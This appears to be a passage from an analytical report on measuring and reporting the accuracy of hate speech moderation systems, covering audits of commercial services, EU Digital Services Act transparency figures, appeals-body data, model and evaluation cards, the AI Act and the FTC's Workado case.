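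Time may not explain the weak link. The researchers ranked models by average score over the six years, which doesn't measure stability, so a model that declined steadily could rank above one that never changed. The Reddit posts also differ from the benchmarks in place, platform and labelling rules. The safest conclusion is that a model's good rank on one hate speech dataset is weak evidence of how it will rank on another.

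### Error rates of five commercial services

Commercial moderation services return scores for categories such as "hate" or "insult". Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of these services. They used four English datasets, each with roughly as many hateful texts as harmless ones. ToxiGen (machine-written) and SBIC (mostly social media posts) contain a lot of implicit hate, which is expressed through stereotypes or hints instead of slurs. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain more explicit hate.

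Each cell in the table gives the false-negative rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% |
| Google Natural Language | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% |
| OpenAI moderation | 54% / 6% | 53% / 9% | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% |
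| Perspective | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% |

This report corrects OpenAI's false-negative rate on ToxiGen from the paper's 33% to about 54%, the rate implied by the paper's accuracy and false-positive rate for the same test.

No service did well on all four datasets. Amazon's had error rates of about 8% on Civil Comments but missed half the hateful texts in ToxiGen. Even with error rates of 8%, only about one in twelve of its flags would be correct on a live platform if hate were as rare there as in the random tweets.

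Perspective's results show the risk of relying on a seller's own test set. Its AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, published, and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. Its threshold was also too high for implicit hate. On ToxiGen it missed 75% of the hateful texts despite an AUC of 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

### Results by target group

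Hartmann and colleagues report most of their group results as AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They calculate it on a sample in which half the texts concern the group and half come from the whole dataset. The table shows the results on ToxiGen.

| Target group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
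| Black people | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Disabled people | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Jewish people | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Latino people | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Muslims | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The researchers conclude that all five services miss implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The table supports this for Microsoft, whose scores for this group were no better than guessing, and to a lesser extent for Amazon and Perspective. OpenAI's service scored about as well for LGBTQIA+ people as for most other groups. The weakness is specific to implicit hate. On HateXplain, the AUC for LGBTQIA+ people was between 0.75 and 0.95, and for Amazon, Google and OpenAI it was the highest of any group.

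Google's service had the most extreme error rate, wrongly flagging up to 99% of the harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish or disabled people. Of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

The way the researchers combined Google's categories may have contributed to this result. They used the highest score among the categories they judged relevant, and their list of Google's categories includes "Health" and "Religion & belief", which describe a text's topic. If these scores counted, a neutral sentence about Judaism or disability could exceed the threshold because of its subject. This would also explain why replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made little difference to the scores, which puzzled the researchers because Google's service seemed to over-flag texts about Muslims. A score for religious content would be high for both words. An evaluator should repeat the test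 with only the categories for insults and toxic language before treating the 99% as evidence of bias.

### Group names as a cue

The replacement test was part of a larger experiment on whether the services treat a group's name as a sign of hate. Hartmann and colleagues replaced 34 terms for minority groups with terms for the corresponding majority, such as "gay" with "straight", in about 35,000 pairs of sentences. In harmless sentences, most of the minority terms raised the hate score. "Gay" raised it the most, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for all LGBTQIA+ terms was only 0.05, so even a result for one group can hide a serious problem with one word. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

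The researchers then hid individual words in misclassified texts to see which ones most influenced the score. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" pushed harmless texts towards a hateful label, while "lucky", "brave" and "health" pushed hateful texts towards a harmless one. This helps explain how the same service can silence a group by flagging neutral posts that name it, and also fail to protect that group by missing insults that avoid the name.

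Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's, and implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of each service's misses. The researchers sometimes disagreed with the datasets' gold labels. They considered 10% of OpenAI's false positives to be hateful and were unsure about another 13%, so the published error rates count some labeling mistakes as errors by the services.

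### How far moderation systems disagree

A platform's choice of system can determine which posts it removes. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of a group, an insult and sometimes a call to action. The systems were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

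The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. The systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores varied least between systems for some of the worst slurs, and they varied less for hate based on race, gender or sexual orientation than for hate based on class, education or personal interests. Identical sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 from Mistral's service and 0.42 from OpenAI's.

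These gaps overstate the disagreement about what to remove, because the systems use different scales. Mistral's service flags a text that scores above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flags one that scores above about 0.40. Each service's average score for "woke people" is above its own threshold, so the two may have given many of the sentences the same label. Fasching and Lelkes also included groups that many hate speech policies don't protect, such as anti-vaxxers, and systems with different policies should disagree about those.

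Sentences that praise a group are stronger evidence that the systems disagree. For sentences that called people "great" but named them with a slur against Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service averaged between 0.02 and 0.14, far below its threshold. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. A firm that switched supplier would therefore change how it moderates reclaimed slurs and praise for hate groups, perhaps without realising it.

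The study can't show which system is right, because it has no human judgements for comparison. The researchers are now collecting some, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its averages leave out some of the hardest cases.

### What has changed since the audits

Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but they describe the audit as a snapshot. The companies can change a service at any time, and customers may not notice. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and others, which found that updates to Perspective had made its scores unreliable for comparisons over time.

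OpenAI has since replaced the model that Hartmann and colleagues audited. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced a successor built on GPT-4o and described it as more accurate, especially in languages other than English. Fasching and Lelkes tested this successor. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 2025 as the shutdown date for the old model, so the good results for OpenAI's service in the group table come from a model that is no longer available.

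*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on about 7,800 English texts written by language models and labelled by people. Both had an F1 of 0.838, and Perspective had 0.819. The new model had slightly higher recall and slightly lower precision. This shows no clear gain in English, though it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about other languages. On comments written by people, the new model's F1 was only 0.52 and Perspective's was 0.48.

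In the same study, Becker and colleagues gave each system the threshold that maximised its overall F1. Among texts about gay people, Perspective then correctly flagged 87 and wrongly flagged 508, including one that called gay people "awesome". The original version of the study did not have this problem, and the researchers suspect that their thresholds caused it. Deployers who tune a threshold on overall performance should therefore recheck the false-positive rate for each group.

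There appears to be no published retest of the Amazon, Google or Microsoft services. Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Nobody will then be able to check how its errors differed between groups or rerun the measurements that earlier studies made with it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 papers on or using the service, including 50 that used it to study online discussion and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

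## Accuracy figures that platforms must publish under EU law

Researchers could audit Perspective and the other commercial services by sending them texts. They can't do this with the systems that Facebook, TikTok and YouTube run on their own users' posts, so they depend on the figures those companies publish. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires the companies to publish some of these figures.

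Article 15(1)(e) requires online services, apart from small firms, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42(2)(c) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by the EU's 24 official languages. These platforms must report every six months.

### What the reporting template covers

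Before the common template, platforms chose their own indicators. X's *DSA Transparency Report* from that period used the number of appeals and successful appeals to represent its error rate, which leaves out every wrongful removal that the user didn't appeal.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835*, adopted on 4 November 2024, introduced a common template for data from 1 July 2025 onward. The template includes accuracy, precision and recall, but it breaks down accuracy differently from the number of moderation actions.

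| Figure | By category of content | By language |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of illegal content from users | Yes | No |
| Actions on the platform's own initiative | Yes | No |
| Actions taken by software alone | Yes, for own-initiative actions | Yes, for the largest platforms |
| Accuracy, precision and recall | No | Yes, for the largest platforms |
| Appeals and reversals | No | No |

A platform must therefore publish how many posts it acted on as hate speech, but not how often those decisions were correct. It can report its accuracy in Slovak without revealing how well it recognises hate speech in that language. The language breakdown also leaves out Arabic and Turkish, which many people in the EU speak. Hate speech models scored poorly on both languages in *HATEDAY*.

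The template's hate speech count leaves out much of the misogyny, because incitement to hatred against women has a separate subcategory and the instructions give the more specific category priority.

Two other instructions could make the published figures more informative. One requires platforms to use a separate row for each type of moderation system, so a platform with a dedicated hate speech classifier should report that classifier's accuracy. But a platform that enforces all its rules with one general language model can report a single set of figures, so this requirement will become less informative as platforms replace specialised classifiers with general models.

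The template also has a free-text field in which platforms should describe, "where possible", how accuracy varies between groups, such as demographic categories. This is the closest the template comes to a request for results by target group, but platforms can omit these results if they consider them impossible to produce.

### Why removed posts can't show what a platform missed

A platform can estimate precision by checking a random sample of the posts it removed. Recall also depends on the violating posts it left up, which that sample doesn't include.

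Suppose 10,000 posts on a platform break its rules. Software correctly removes 4,000 of them, moderators remove another 300 after complaints, and 5,700 stay up. The software's recall is 40%. But if the platform looks only at the 4,300 posts it removed, the software appears to have caught 93% of the violations. That figure would be the same if 50,000 violating posts had stayed up.

The figure can improve when moderation gets worse. If the moderators removed 100 posts instead of 300, the software's apparent recall would rise from 93% to 98%, even though 200 more violating posts would stay up.

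To estimate the real recall, the platform would have to check posts it left up. In a random sample of 10,000, people would find about 57 violations, which would put recall between roughly 35% and 47%. This range is imprecise but far more informative than the 93% figure.

The template doesn't make this requirement clear. Under its instructions, platforms report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". If the instructions are taken literally, recall is always 100%, because the software removed all of that content. In a separate free-text field, platforms report a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. That figure depends on what the platform missed, but the template doesn't require it by category either.

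### What eight platforms reported

The first reports to use the template appeared in February 2026. The European Commission welcomed the change in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), citing the volume of moderation decisions as something readers can now compare across platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) shows that comparing accuracy across the eight largest social media platforms is much harder.

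The table gives the overall figures collected for the second half of 2025. The last column is calculated from those figures, as explained below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages | About 7% |
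| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country | About 1% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | By country | About 59% |

Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures, since a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it also describes as reporting by country. It mentions only one split by type of system, which is YouTube's separate file for adverts.

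The last column shows that the platforms probably measured accuracy on very different mixes of content. If a share v of the items broke the rules, the system missed v(1 − R) of all items and wrongly flagged vR(1 − P)/P, where P is precision and R is recall. Together these errors make up 1 − A, where A is accuracy, so

v = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For TikTok, this is 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%. The calculation assumes that a platform measured all three figures on the same items, and the results are rough because several platforms rounded their figures.

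TikTok's figures therefore seem to come from a sample in which nearly all the content broke the rules, as one would expect if TikTok measured recall mainly on posts it had removed. Facebook's figures imply a sample of mostly harmless content, which is closer to what a platform handles every day. Platforms that measure recall properly will tend to look worse than those that don't. Facebook's recall of 52% may well be more realistic, but a reader comparing the two figures would conclude that TikTok catches almost twice as large a share of violations.

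Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same items, because accuracy would have to be at least about 90% with that precision and recall. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original version on 1 April, so the published figures may have changed.

YouTube's accuracy on user content is almost exactly what a system that flagged nothing would score, because about 99% of the items were harmless. If its reported recall is taken at face value, the software caught about one violation in 670. This may be because YouTube counts only removals without human involvement and sends most suspected violations to reviewers. YouTube also gave ranges instead of single values, so its figures are approximate.

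In August, most of the eight platforms published reports covering the first half of 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. No similar comparison of those reports appears to exist yet.

### TikTok's automatic removals

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and its software handled 93.8% of them without human review, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today. TikTok also reported a recall of 93.8%, which suggests that it calculated recall as the software's share of all removals. That calculation would leave out violations that nobody removed.

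TikTok also said that 97.6% of the automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The software made about 105 million removals, so the other 2.4% comes to about 2.5 million wrong removals, or nearly 14,000 a day.

The estimate of 2.5 million is fair if people checked a random sample of TikTok's decisions. If TikTok counted a removal as correct unless the user successfully appealed, the true number could be higher, because the estimate leaves out wrongful removals that users accepted or didn't notice.

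The total now includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. For the first half of 2025, when the total excluded comments, TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals. If removals of other content stayed at about that level, comments now make up roughly three quarters of the total, and the precision figure mostly measures how well TikTok moderates comments.

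None of this shows how accurate TikTok is on hate speech. Suppose hate speech accounts for 2% of the automatic removals. TikTok could be wrong about half of those and still have an overall precision of 97.6%, as long as it was right about 98.6% of the rest. Around a million posts would then have been wrongly removed as hate speech, and the published figure would not show it.

A separate TikTok report on hate speech doesn't fill this gap. According to the report, as quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the same six months and reviewed 88.7% of flagged content within 24 hours. Of the content it took down for breaking its rules, TikTok removed 96.3% before any user reported it. These figures measure speed and who found the content first, not whether TikTok's decisions were correct.

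For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today reports about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them automated, but gives no precision figure. If precision were the same as before, about 2.3 million of the automated removals would be wrong.

### How other content affects a pooled figure

Instagram's earlier reports show how much the mix of removals can change. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compiles Instagram's removals by policy from four DSA reports that predate the template. The table shows the figures from two of those reports.

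| | Second report | Fourth report |
|---|---|---|
| All removals | 37.0 million | 6.8 million |
| Spam | 80% | 48% |
| Hate speech | 4% | 11% |
| Hate speech removals that were automated | 92% | 89% |

A pooled precision figure in the second report would mainly have described spam detection. Suppose precision was 99% on spam and 90% on everything else in both periods. The pooled figure would fall from 97.2% to 94.3% between the two reports, although neither precision had changed. An increase in spam could also hide a decline in precision on hate speech.

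These counts are useful because they show how many people a hate speech classifier affects. In the period covered by the fourth report, Instagram's software removed about 640,000 items as hate speech. If its precision on them was 95%, 32,000 of those removals were wrong, and if it was 70%, 192,000 were. Instagram could narrow that range by publishing one more number, the software's precision on hate speech.

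Precision figures for the same platform can also differ because they cover different decisions. Instagram's DSA report gives 97% for automated moderation in the EU, whereas Meta's worldwide figure was "more than 87%". The two figures cover different regions and periods, and probably different kinds of removal, so they don't necessarily conflict.

### Why outsiders can't check the figures

The DSA also requires platforms to send the Commission a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision that restricts a user's content. The statements go into a public database, and the eight platforms submitted about 630 million in the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' reports, which should describe the same actions.

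For some platforms the totals were close. Facebook reported 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, and the database had 184 million. But YouTube reported 30 million such actions on user content, while the database had only 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, against 150,000 in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

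These mismatches show that platforms apply basic terms such as "automated" inconsistently. The accuracy figures depend on those terms, but the mismatches don't prove that the figures are wrong.

Outsiders can't use the database to recalculate accuracy either. Its entries describe each decision but don't include the post or a link to it, so nobody outside the platform can judge whether the decision was right. Posts the platform left up have no entry unless it restricted them in some other way. The largest platforms must also undergo yearly independent audits, but the public still has to rely on the platforms' own accuracy figures.

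### Disputes over hate speech that platforms left up

Users can challenge a platform's decision before an independent dispute body certified under the DSA. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reviews the posts themselves and publishes its results by type of content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre was able to review 1,433 cases in which a platform had refused to remove a post reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of them (70%).

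| Platform | Refusals reviewed | Platform judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 58% |

These figures exclude default decisions, in which the Centre rules for the user because the platform failed to supply the content. Default decisions made up 72% of the Centre's rulings, mostly on suspended accounts. Including them would have made the platforms look much worse, even though the Centre had not reviewed what those users posted.

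The Centre judged each post against the platform's own rules, so a stricter legal definition of hate speech can't explain the disagreements. Its reviewers' judgements still serve as gold labels, and other reviewers might have decided some borderline cases differently.

The 70% figure covers only cases brought to the Centre, in which someone reported a post, the platform refused to remove it, and someone challenged the refusal. It excludes posts that the platform removed correctly. GCN's headline, *Social media platforms fail to remove 70% of hate speech content*, therefore misreports the figure as the share of all hate speech that platforms leave up.

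Suppose two platforms each receive 100,000 reports of hate speech. The first wrongly leaves up 1,400 posts and the second wrongly leaves up 40,000. If, on each platform, campaigners challenge 1,000 of these mistakes and 430 correct decisions to leave a post up, the Centre will overturn about 70% of the challenged decisions for both platforms, although the second made almost 29 times as many mistakes.

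Campaign groups supplied many of the cases. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes over content left online, and the Centre sided with them in 68%. Groups like these know the rules and have good reason to choose clear violations. Another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a single football match, and the Centre overturned all 20 of the decisions it had reviewed so far. One event can therefore affect a platform's rate, and the gap between TikTok and YouTube may partly reflect which posts people chose to challenge.

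The cases also don't show how well the software performs on its own. When a reported post stays up, a classifier may have missed it, a moderator may have misjudged it, or both.

Disputes can still help identify a language and type of content for which moderation is less accurate. digiQ, a Slovak organisation, mostly submitted hate speech in Slovak, including attacks on Roma people, and the Centre overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed. This gives a regulator good reason to ask for recall on hate speech in Slovak, which the template doesn't require. The high overturn rate doesn't establish that platforms are worse at Slovak than at other languages, because digiQ may have chosen especially clear cases.

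The Centre reviewed far fewer complaints from people whose own posts had been removed as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform in 35 of 77 (45%). The gap between these 35 cases and the 1,006 wrongful refusals is weak evidence that platforms miss hate speech much more often than they remove harmless posts. Organisations can collect hundreds of hateful posts that are still online, whereas a wrongful removal is usually visible only to the person who wrote the post.

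A random sample of each platform's refusals would avoid most of these problems. If the Centre's reviewers judged 300 randomly chosen refusals by one platform to remove posts reported as hate speech, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about six percentage points. The same precision for each of the 24 official languages would take 7,200 reviews per platform, about five times the number of hate speech refusals the Centre reviewed for all platforms in a year.

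## What model developers publish, and what deployers and regulators can demand

EU law requires large platforms to publish some accuracy figures, though these are patchy. Developers of the language models used in moderation mostly decide which test results to release. A newspaper that wants to know how well a model recognises German-language hate speech against women therefore depends on the developer having tested this and chosen to publish the result. Since 2018, researchers have proposed ways to make publishing such results routine.

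### Model cards, breakdowns and item-by-item results

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page "model card" with every model. The card lists the model's intended and unsuitable uses, the test data, and the results for each relevant group and combination of groups, with confidence intervals. They proposed this because serious biases in released systems had come to light only after the people affected complained.

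One of the two example cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" covers Perspective's toxicity classifier. It includes a definition of toxicity, a warning against fully automated moderation, and separate results for sentences that mention different groups. The classifier's first version did badly on sentences with the words "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while the fifth version performed more evenly across groups. An overall score could have hidden both the problem and the improvement.

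Even this card would not have given a buyer enough information. Its test sentences came from templates, and its measure was a form of AUC, which doesn't show how many toxic comments a model misses at a given threshold. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective could have a good AUC on a dataset and still miss most of its hateful texts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding a slider to digital cards so readers can see results at different thresholds, which would expose this problem. They also acknowledge that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

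A breakdown can mislead if its design doesn't suit the question. Barocas and colleagues describe the design choices, using face recognition as their main example, and several of those choices apply directly to moderation.

An evaluator first has to decide whether to look for a gap or explain one. Template sentences like those in *HateCheck* are better for explaining a gap, but they miss failures that occur only on kinds of posts the templates leave out, such as long or sarcastic ones.

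The evaluator must also decide which part of a system to test. Barocas and colleagues warn that if face identification is tested only on images in which software has detected a face, the test leaves out every face the software missed. Similarly, if a platform uses a keyword filter to choose which posts a language model classifies, testing the model only on those posts leaves out every hateful post the filter did not select.

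Group labels can be a problem too. Barocas and colleagues point out that guessing people's race or gender can be inaccurate and intrusive, and that some people may not want a dataset to record it. Labellers can often tell from the text which group a post targets, but not which group its author belongs to. So it is easier to test whether a model misses attacks on gay people than whether it wrongly flags posts by gay people.

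No developer can anticipate every breakdown of its results that readers will want. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) therefore asks researchers to publish the result for every test item, along with the item's labels and other relevant features. It also asks for detailed breakdowns in papers and for benchmarks that vary important features systematically. It cites a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

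*TweetEval*'s best model never labelled a climate change tweet "against", which can be seen only in the published item-by-item predictions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) renews the call to release such data and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million model responses to over 160,000 test items. Outsiders can use such data to find faulty test items as well as weak models.

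### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two recent proposals with confusingly similar names try to standardise how developers and evaluators report results.

| | EvalCards (November 2025) | Evaluation Cards (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the entries | The model's developer | Mostly software that collects published results |
| Main contents | Types of input and output, languages tested, capability and safety scores, outside risk assessments | Scores, test settings, benchmark documentation, who reported each result |
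| Most detailed result | One score per benchmark and prompting method | One measure on one part of a benchmark |

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in their card for three models using public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets. If the datasets were weighted equally, the model could have scored zero on one and still reached that average with a mean of 96.7 on the other five. The card repeats the average in a single row, so it would not reveal a low score on any one dataset.

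Dhar and colleagues found no specific safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base. Its developer reported training it on 119 languages but did not clearly identify which ones it had tested. They examined the benchmarks separately and could establish that these covered 63 languages. For Gemini Flash 2.0, Google listed the languages the model was "trained to work on" and mentioned an internal safety review, but published no concrete findings from it. Dhar and colleagues could not determine which metric was used for any of the 13 benchmark scores on the model's card.

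These three models are now old, and three cases can't show how common such gaps are. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence, from about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It organises each score by benchmark family, any composite index, benchmark, part of the benchmark (a "split") and measure. It then checks whether others could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others.

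Of the results examined, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This comparison ignores sampling error, so some differences may be due to chance.

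The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. This figure probably overstates the problem, because their software takes much of its background information from automatically generated benchmark cards and could match cards to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A benchmark without a matching card could score poorly even if its original paper documents it well.

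The repeatability check also doesn't require a hate speech result to include the definition used in the prompt. That definition is essential to moderation because it can change the correct label. For an ordinary benchmark, the check requires at least the model's temperature (how random its answers are) and the maximum length of its answer, but the length limit hardly matters when the answer is "hate" or "not hate".

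An EvalCard would probably have one row for Hy4's results on *HateCheck*, with its balanced accuracy of 0.959. An Evaluation Card can include a separate result for sentences about women, where Hy4 missed 9.8% of the hateful ones. But the software can display that result only if somebody has measured and published it.

### Writing hateful text and labelling it

Developers of leading models publish their safety results in long "system cards" or "model cards". Readers can easily mistake a result about hateful content for evidence about moderation. To test whether a model writes hateful text, evaluators ask it to write some, for example a joke that insults immigrants, and count how often it complies. To test labelling, they give it other people's posts and compare its answers with human labels.

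A model can be good at refusing to write hateful text but bad at classifying it. A model that avoids slurs in every context may reliably refuse to write hateful jokes but also refuse to label posts that contain slurs, including many that moderators most need to find.

OpenAI highlights results about GPT-6 Astra's own conduct, reporting that it responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for the next version covers harmlessness, the safety of AI agents and malicious influence campaigns, among other topics. Google says its cards, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), provide essential information on limitations and safety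 performance.

A newspaper can't use results about a model's conduct to estimate how many hateful comments the model would miss. The labelling scores for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 came from outside researchers, including Paschalides and colleagues for hate speech and Li and colleagues for stance.

Reports on dedicated moderation models are more relevant because these models are built to label text. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text under a policy written by the deployer. The report has a section on classification performance, separate from its tests for disallowed content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and another on multilingual performance. Buyers should check what a multilingual section measures, because a model that answers general questions well in German may still be poor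 at recognising German hate speech.

Reports on labelling could include a dated change log, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does. In September 2026, OpenAI used its log to add a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to a moderation model that has passed a test in only one language.

### What the EU AI Act requires

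The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets accuracy requirements only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for groups "on which the system is intended to be used". The provider must keep similar information in its technical documentation for the authorities. These requirements were postponed in 2026 and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

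The wording on groups may not cover the targets of hate speech. The people "on which" a moderation system is used are most naturally the users whose posts it judges. On that reading, a provider might have to report how often the system wrongly flags posts by Muslims, but not how often it misses attacks on Muslims.

Ordinary content moderation doesn't appear to be high-risk under the Act, which lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and migration but doesn't list moderation. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, which is not the purpose of a hate speech classifier.

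The same classifier could become high-risk in another setting. If an employer used it to search job applicants' old posts for hate speech, it would probably fall under the entry for tools that evaluate candidates. Police use could also qualify if the classifier helped to profile suspects or assess the reliability of evidence. The accuracy duties in Articles 13 and 15 therefore depend on how an organisation uses a classifier, not on how many people its errors affect, so a platform that judges millions of posts a day may have no duty under them. Large platforms must still publish the figures that the Digital Services Act requires.

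The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Developers must also give firms that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations". The minimum information they must give these firms includes the model's intended tasks, input and output formats, and information about its training data, but not accuracy figures by task, group or language.

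Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must include evaluation results in their documentation for the authorities. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate and adversarially test these models. But this testing is meant to find and reduce large-scale risks, so a developer could comply without measuring how well the model labels abortion tweets.

Two gaps limit what a small deployer can learn under these rules. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from its documentation duties, and many moderation systems could use such models. Any required documentation goes to the firm that integrates the model, which may be the seller of a moderation service rather than the newspaper that buys it. The newspaper would have to request accuracy figures in its contract.

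Official guidance can help deployers and regulators decide what to ask for, although it isn't binding. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results.

### The Workado case

US regulators can act against a misleading accuracy claim even without a law on AI testing. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Workado, a company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado had developed the tool to classify academic writing, and independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general content.

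If half the texts in such a test are AI-written, a coin toss would be 50% accurate. Even if the tool did reach 98% on academic writing, and only 53% on general writing, a test set with nine academic texts for every general one would have given an overall score of 93.5%. A buyer who wanted to check blog posts could not have learned from that score that the tool did little better than chance on general writing.

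Workado settled with the FTC, whose final order prohibits it from making claims about the effectiveness of AI-content detectors without reliable evidence. A company that advertises a hate speech classifier as "95% accurate" could face a similar case if it measured accuracy only on English posts with obvious slurs and its customers moderate other kinds of text.

The case has limited value as a precedent because it was settled before any court ruled on how closely test data must match a product's advertised use. It also concerned a claim the company had chosen to make. The FTC can challenge a misleading figure, but a seller can avoid that risk by publishing no figure.

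### The dispute over fuller reporting

The most obvious objection to detailed breakdowns is the work and expense they require. Burnell and colleagues accept that annotating the features of every test item takes a lot of work and that dividing data into small groups can produce false findings. Dhar and colleagues want reports to be easy to write and oppose requirements that would impose excessive computing costs on developers.

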